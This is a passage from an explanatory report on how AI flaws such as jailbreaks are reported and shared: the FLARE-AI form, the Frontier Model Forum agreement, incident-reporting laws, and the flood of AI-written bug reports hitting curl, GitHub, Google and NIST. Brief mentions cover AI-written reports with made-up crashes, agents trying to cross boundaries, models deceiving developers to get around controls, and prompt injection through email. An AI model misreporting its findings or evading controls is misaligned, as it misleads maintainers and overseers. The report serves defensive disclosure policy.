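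Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak, the risk would be about 10% with five recipients and 45% with 30. The researcher would do better to choose the affected developers and one coordinator than to select every possible recipient.

She also has to know which developers are affected. FLARE-AI suggests recipients for the models she names, but she may have tested only one. CERT/CC is most useful for finding the others. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports sent there from FLARE-AI arrive in VINCE, where CERT/CC and the AI response team review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team, said that a reporter who spots a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors share the weakness. Her staff can check this and can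 issue a vulnerability note or a CVE number.

### Has anyone used it?

Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had previously found. The researchers ran into unclear terms, questions with no "unknown" option, and file uploads with nowhere to explain what the file was. The team then fixed these problems.

Academic researchers the team consulted pointed out that a flaw such as sycophancy may look trivial in one conversation but serious across millions, so the form now asks separately about harm to individuals and harm to society. Reporters generally wanted fewer questions and recipients wanted more, which is why much of the form is optional.

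The question about harm can be ambiguous. In the paper's sample report, the answer is "yes" for the attack that recovered the final layer of older OpenAI models, but Carlini's group had OpenAI's permission to extract those layers. Someone else could reasonably have answered "no", and recipients would then have received a vulnerability report instead of a security incident report.

The sessions were a good way to find faults in a form, but they could not show whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report flaws or developers to fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future work. Carnegie Mellon's announcement in July 2026 did not include the number of reports. The following month, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and said it depended on developers choosing to engage. It is encouraging that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped with the design,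 but FLARE-AI delivers some reports by ordinary email, which a company can ignore as easily as an email from the researcher.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest American developers already have a private way to warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It focuses mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so the painkiller error would not belong in it.

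Competitors who exchange information risk violating antitrust law, and they may also fear giving away trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year on the legal terms of its information-sharing agreement. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a member may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, it may train a classifier on a competitor's jailbreak or add the jailbreak to its own tests, but it may not use the jailbreak in an advertisement.

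The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them strengthen their models. The Forum gave no counts or examples, so outsiders can't tell whether members share most of the jailbreaks they receive or only a few. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

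*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests some of the agreement's limits. Of the two models that were cheap to jailbreak, one came from SpaceXAI, which doesn't belong to the Forum, and the other from Google, which does. SpaceXAI had no access to the other companies' warnings through the agreement. Google presumably did, but its model was still vulnerable to known kinds of attack, and warnings help only if the company that receives them acts on them.

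The Claude Fable 5 case was a harder test, because Amazon and Anthropic are both members and the agreement covers the kind of finding Amazon made. But Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence when the government acted. The two companies may have talked beforehand, but the agreement evidently didn't ensure that Anthropic could examine the finding before officials ordered restrictions on its model.

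The Forum plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other leading developers. An independent researcher would still have no way to share a jailbreak directly through the Forum. She could report it to a member and hope that the member passed it on.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an organisation that would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identities it had checked, and grade each report against a rubric that all the leading developers had helped write. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay her a bounty, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took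 to fix.

It could also host shared collections of jailbreaks for developers to train their classifiers on. This could help smaller companies a great deal, because they receive fewer reports to learn from.

NVIDIA and its partners have a different plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which concentrates on events rather than jailbreaks. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that more than 120 organisations back it. Companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI, and the exchange would promptly notify anyone affected. It could also publish tests and detection rules based on the reports. One security specialist told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable part, because an agent's failed attempts to cross a boundary never make the news.

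| Arrangement | Who can send a report | Who receives it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Affected vendors, later the public | Working, and open to AI reports |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Whoever the reporter chooses | Open, with its effect unmeasured |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | The other members | Working, with its extent unclear |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Users and researchers, after identity checks | Affected developers and governments, later the public | Proposal |
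| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Organisations that have had incidents or near misses | Affected organisations, then wider guidance | Draft |

The US government also has a clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, but it is for software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Steptoe, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set it up with the AI industry to coordinate finding and fixing them. AI can help find such bugs in products like Larch's, but a jailbreak of the AI itself falls outside the clearinghouse's purpose as described.

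### Who pays and who is trusted

CERT/CC depends on US government money. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), calls it an "industry-supported non-profit". Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the participating developers pay for the bounties, but don't say who would pay the salaries of the people who grade the reports.

Any source of funding will make someone suspicious. Researchers may doubt that a body funded by developers will rate a developer's model poorly. Developers may be wary of a government body after officials took Fable 5 offline within hours of receiving a report. Foreign developers have more reason to be cautious. DeepSeek answered CERT/CC about a jailbreak that was about to become public anyway, but a Chinese company might hesitate to join a permanent exchange that shared its unfixed flaws with American agencies.

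Charging each developer a fixed annual fee based on its revenue would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, because no company could cut its payments after a bad grade without leaving the scheme, which everyone would notice. Developers should not hold a majority on the board. The draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange has a similar rule that would prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings, though vendors acting together might still be able to.

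Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest telling governments and developers at the same time. Under that approach, Anthropic would have received the Amazon report when the Commerce Department did. But officials would also receive a jailbreak report before it had been graded, and they have already shown that they may act first. The clearinghouse could reduce that danger by marking the first notice as unconfirmed.

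### Competition and liability

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, and they blame competitive incentives. The Forum's progress report shows that some sharing happens in private. Both can be true, since a company may exchange its own research on biological jailbreaks without passing on most of the reports it receives from outsiders.

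Competition is probably less of an obstacle to sharing jailbreaks than to sharing most business secrets. Once a developer has repaired its own model, it loses little by warning a rival, except the chance to boast that the rival's model is weaker. It also benefits from helping to prevent a disaster, since one caused by any company's chatbot would bring stricter rules for all of them. Developers have a stronger reason to stay silent before their repair is ready, because a warning would reveal that their own model is still vulnerable. A coordinator can help by passing on the jailbreak without naming who reported it.

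Liability is harder to deal with. Fear of lawsuits may keep some developers from answering researchers, and it could also make them reluctant to receive warnings from each other. The Forum says information sharing soon loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive disadvantage. It also warns against schemes in which sharing information accidentally creates a legal duty to report it.

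Software companies also worried that sharing information about cyber threats would expose them to lawsuits and antitrust claims. In 2015 the US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gave companies some protection from both. A comparable law for jailbreaks should protect only the sharing. If it also excused a developer that received a warning and did nothing for six months, it would remove one of the best reasons to fix the flaw.

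### When the law requires a report

Developers must report some incidents to governments. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. A company reports an incident to an authority after an event that meets a legal definition. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its presentation to a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) says that authorities can use incident reports to prevent repeats, notice new risks and check whether safety measures work.

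Four laws matter most here. Three concern incidents, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also covers vulnerabilities.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
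| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" |
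| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with a warning within 24 hours and details within 72 |

The operations in the table are the calculations used to train a model, a rough measure of its scale.

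None of these laws would normally require anyone to report the researcher's jailbreak as long as nobody had misused it. SB 53 covers injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. That last category doesn't require an injury, but it doesn't cover a jailbreak, because in a jailbreak it is a user who gets around the controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

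The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious injury. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, such as the theft of its weights, as serious incidents. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in medicine and hiring.

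The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring makers to report flaws, but they must report a vulnerability only when they have reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. They may report others voluntarily. It is debatable whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act, as it is in the CVE Program. A chatbot that people use only through a website may also fall outside the Act, which covers products and the remote services they need to work.

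Suppose a criminal uses the jailbreak to write an attack on Larch's file server, which Larch sells in the EU. A surgery loses its records for a week, and a patient dies as a result. Larch must send its first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting the bug. If the chatbot's developer learns that its model was involved, it may have to report the death under the EU AI Act, within ten days if it follows the code. The developer would probably have nothing to report in California, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

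The painkiller error would be reported even less often. If a patient in the EU took the double dose and suffered serious harm, the model's provider might have to report it. Because the daughter caught the mistake, there was no serious incident.

These thresholds keep the number of reports low, which is partly deliberate. The Forum argues that broad definitions would bury the important reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. Its members would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules. But the argument about volume is fair, because a developer that had to notify the state of every successful jailbreak would send thousands of trivial notices.

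A duty to report only universal jailbreaks that help with weapons or serious cyberattacks would produce far fewer reports than a broader one. The developer could have a few days to confirm the jailbreak and then notify CAISI, or a coordinator that would warn the other developers. Anthropic has already promised the US government prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, so at least one company thinks this is workable.

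None of the four laws requires a developer to warn its competitors. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to tell whoever maintains the component. Larch would therefore have to report the bug in the shared library to the people who wrote it. The rule would not require anyone to warn the developers of the four other chatbots, because those chatbots share a weakness with the first one but no maintained component.

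## Are AI-written bug reports overloading the software system?

AI tools now find bugs in ordinary software faster than people can check and fix them. The routine that Larch followed still gets bugs repaired, but it developed when a skilled person needed days or weeks to find a bug and makers had time to read every report carefully. In 2026 several large bounty programs cut or stopped their payments, and the US government stopped analysing every entry on the CVE List. Anyone who copies the software system for AI flaws needs to know which parts are failing.

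### What happened to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in many devices, including phones, cars and televisions. The project started a bug bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine one AI-written report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

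The invented reports then almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, Stenberg reported that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, although nearly every reporter now used AI. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share of real ones had at least tripled, which means at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. He expected curl to publish about 50 in 2026, but later reported that 81 had already been confirmed that year (Stenberg, 2026).

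Stenberg suspects that money attracted many of the bad reports. But AI models also improved during those months, and according to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, did not have a surge like curl's in 2025. Ending the payments may have improved the reports, but it did not reduce their number for long.

Good reports take more work to handle than bad ones. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a good report takes hours or days, though fixing the bug is usually quick. People running similar tools also report the same bug several times. In his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that about ten reports a day had been arriving, which would take 20 hours a day to assess even at two hours each.

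Curl responded by ending the embargo on most of its bugs. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read them too. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that he sees no way to avoid that risk, but that curl limits it by keeping the more serious bugs private. Over the last few years, curl has been able to quickly rate more than 90% of submissions as below high severity. The CVE Program's rules stop companies from hiding their bugs, but they also make volunteers process trivial ones. Stenberg says he can't simply dismiss these, because the program has an appeals process and someone else would then assign them CVE numbers.

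In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the results:

| Curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

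The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. The scanner was good at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether they affected security. About 43% of other reports that year had turned out to be ordinary bugs. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which explains part of the difference.

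Some readers have told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the AI-written reports are typically accurate, though too wordy, and that ignoring a real vulnerability would leave users exposed.

### Bounties cut back

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, saw a sharp rise in reports that showed no real effect on security. It first tried asking for better reports. GitHub says it welcomes AI tools, but it requires researchers to check the results themselves and send a working proof of concept.

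In July 2026 GitHub went further and split its bounty in two. It pays $10,000 for a critical vulnerability in the public programme and at least $30,000 in a new programme for invited researchers (GitHub, 2026). The public programme previously paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for one, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A researcher can qualify for an invitation with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a good record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they build a good record.

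Google's open-source bug bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October. It had paid between $100 and $31,337 per report (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme still accepts supply-chain reports, and researchers can report some bugs affecting Google Cloud through another programme (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google has promised an update in early 2027.

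According to a summary on daily.dev, Google had already begun requiring stronger evidence, such as a patch that the project had accepted or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-testing service. The later freeze suggests that requiring proof does little if a person still has to check the proof in every report.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards for years, also paused its payments. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, then stopped paying researchers because it had lost that funding. HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted, as quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

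GitHub's and Google's announcements gave no report counts, so nobody can compare their share of valid reports with curl's. Google's description resembles curl in 2025, when curl was still paying bounties. That fits Stenberg's suspicion about money, though two programmes are too few to settle the question.

### The argument over a longer list

The CVE Program held a forum on AI-enabled bug finding on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants had seen the number of reports grow tenfold or more. Those who sort reports said that obviously bad ones were becoming rarer, but that the reports replacing them were often polished and still wrong. Reviewers may now have to test a bad report before they can reject it, instead of rejecting it at a glance.

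Maintainers complained about duplicate reports and overlong ones. Stig Palmquist, who works with a Perl software archive, wanted reporters to send only what a maintainer needs to reproduce the bug, and wanted more reward for fixing bugs as well as finding them. Broadcom's Ken Williams described companies finding a bug internally and then receiving reports of it from outsiders months later. Abandoned software is a particular difficulty for the people who assign CVE numbers. CISA's Daniel Larson said AI tools were finding bugs in projects where it was unclear who should assign the number.

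AI was also helping to write fixes. Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. Most survey participants still said that automation had not kept up with the volume, and many mentioned burnout. The participants had chosen to attend, and the organisers treated the survey as a trial run.

Jerry Gamblin disagreed in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He argued that the CVE List is growing partly because more organisations now report bugs, that few entries need urgent action, and that talk of catastrophe leads managers to make bad decisions. His figures also show that the total can be misleading. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) counted 46% more CVE records from January to April than forecast, but attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly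 increased their output. The security company Trend Micro (2026) likewise reports that the share of entries rated critical has roughly halved as the list has grown.

Gamblin is right about the people who use the list. A surgery that runs Larch's server needs to act on Larch's bug, and 20,000 extra records about other products don't put it in more danger. But his argument doesn't apply to Stenberg, whose work comes before publication. Curl had to assess all 45 of Anthropic's reports to find the five that belonged on the list. The length of the list is a poor measure of how many reports are waiting, because a finding becomes a CVE record only after people have reviewed it, as Gamblin's colleague Ben Edwards pointed out at the forum.

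### What NIST no longer analyses

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add its own analysis to every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year earlier. NIST analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind (NIST, 2026). NIST's Harold Booth said, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

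NIST now prioritizes three groups of bugs: those that CISA knows attackers have exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). It aims to analyze the exploited bugs within one business day (MeriTalk, 2026). Other records still appear in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It also set aside its entire backlog from before March 2026, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one.

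NIST's notice makes no special provision for AI software. GitLab's prompt injection flaws may qualify for analysis if federal agencies use the affected product. A flaw in a small toolkit for building agents may not qualify until someone exploits it. The flaw's CVE record would still include whatever the CNA provided, but the surgery's contractor could miss it if his scanner relied on NIST's product list. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, but the contractor would first have to know the record existed.

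Proposals in Congress would have NIST track AI flaws, but NIST can't keep up with its existing database of software flaws, and AI flaws are harder to verify. Such a law would need to include money for staff.

### When the finder is an AI company

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported in April that CISA wanted AI companies more closely involved in numbering bugs. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies could, for an initial six months, assign numbers to bugs that their models find in other people's software. The pilot does not cover flaws in the models themselves.

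A participating company must have a person validate each finding and must supply reproducible evidence. It must also check for duplicates, identify the affected versions as clearly as it can, and offer a fix where feasible, unless the maker has said it doesn't want one. The company should not assign a number to a bug that could cause harm only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

Before assigning a number, the AI company checks who has the right to assign it. If the maker is a CNA, the AI company must leave the number to the maker. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the AI company should work with that one. Otherwise, the AI company tells the maker that the maker may choose any CNA. If no other CNA has assigned the number and published the record after 72 hours, the AI company can do so itself.

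Curl is a CNA, so under these rules Anthropic could not have assigned CVE numbers to the 45 findings. A small project that isn't a CNA would have less protection. If a company had numbered everything in a batch like curl's, 40 of the 45 records would have described things the maintainers did not consider vulnerabilities. Human validation should prevent some of these records if the validator understands how people use the product.

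Seventy-two hours is also very short for a volunteer, who might be away for a long weekend. Larch needed five weeks to write its patch. The pilot has separate instructions for companies to notify makers before going public and to avoid exposing bugs that have no fix, so a company should presumably hold back the record during an embargo. Stating this in the 72-hour rule would be safer.

OpenAI takes a more patient approach to bugs it finds in other companies' software. Under its policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it contacts the maker privately and by default sets no deadline. It expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. It keeps the right to publish when, for example, that would serve the public interest.

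This is easier on an overloaded maintainer than Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but it again leaves makers with no reason to hurry. Bugs are also less likely to stay secret, because curl's duplicate reports show that people with similar tools find the same bugs, and some of those people will be attackers. A better arrangement would limit each finder's weekly reports to the number the maker can handle, keep a deadline for each report, and have serious ones sent sooner. The pilot includes a request that companies support "disclosure pacing", but it sets no numbers. Stenberg had to pace Anthropic's batch himself, passing it to his curl team over several days.

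### Which remedies work for AI flaws

Automated tools can produce jailbreak reports as cheaply as software bug reports. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost $330, and people at the DEF CON trial mass-produced jailbreaks by hand. Anyone opening a new channel for reporting AI flaws should therefore expect a very large number of reports, but some of the remedies used for software need to be adapted for flaws that appear only some of the time.

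| Remedy | For a software bug | For an intermittent AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A test that triggers the bug | Exact inputs, with counts of attempts and successes |
| Automatic first check | Do the named files and functions exist? | Do the model version and the logged conversation exist? |
| Removing duplicates | Is the same code at fault? | Does one repair stop both? |
| Limits on new reporters | A few reports until they have a record | The same |
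| A suggested fix | A patch | Variants for training a classifier |
| Public handling of minor reports | Bugs below high severity | Errors that attackers can't use |

The requirements for proof need the biggest change, because a tester who makes enough attempts will get some successes by chance. Suppose a program sends a model 10,000 different prompts, each with a 1% chance of getting a forbidden answer. About 100 will succeed, and the tester can report each one with a genuine transcript. If the developer reruns those 100 prompts 20 times each, about 98 will succeed at most once. The tester has found that the model gives a forbidden answer about 1% of the time, which may justify one report, but not 100.

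At one cent per attempt, those reruns would cost $20, plus the cost of judging the answers. Software can do much of this work before anyone reads the report, an advantage that curl's maintainers lacked. But an expert still has to decide whether a forbidden answer would help an attacker, just as curl's maintainers had to decide which bugs mattered.

Duplicate reports are harder to recognise for a model than for ordinary software, because they can't be traced to the same faulty line of code. A developer could retrain its classifier on one report, as Peng and colleagues did, and then rerun the attacks from the others. Reports whose attacks stop working can be filed under the same entry as the first. The developer would need to run each attack enough times to tell whether a drop in its success rate was due to chance. A shared clearinghouse could not test repairs without the developers' cooperation.

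Limits on new reporters can apply unchanged to AI flaws because they depend on the sender's record, not the type of flaw. An allowance of four reports would be enough for the daughter who found the painkiller error. Her report could also go straight into a public queue, as curl's minor bugs do, but a report of a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon could not, even if there were many reports to sort.

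An overloaded programme may also reduce its workload by accepting fewer kinds of report. GitHub generally treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give an AI tool the malicious content. That is reasonable when someone pastes in a suspicious file, but much less so when someone has an agent read their email, because the agent has to read messages from strangers to do its job.

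Even with these remedies, someone must pay people to sort reports. According to the daily.dev summary, Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI have provided $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers process AI-generated reports. Large AI developers can afford to do the same for reports about their own models, while an independent clearinghouse would need a regular budget. Stenberg has rejected charging individual reporters, because international payments are a nuisance and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A company that sends 45 reports at once could reasonably pay for the hours they take, since neither objection applies to it.
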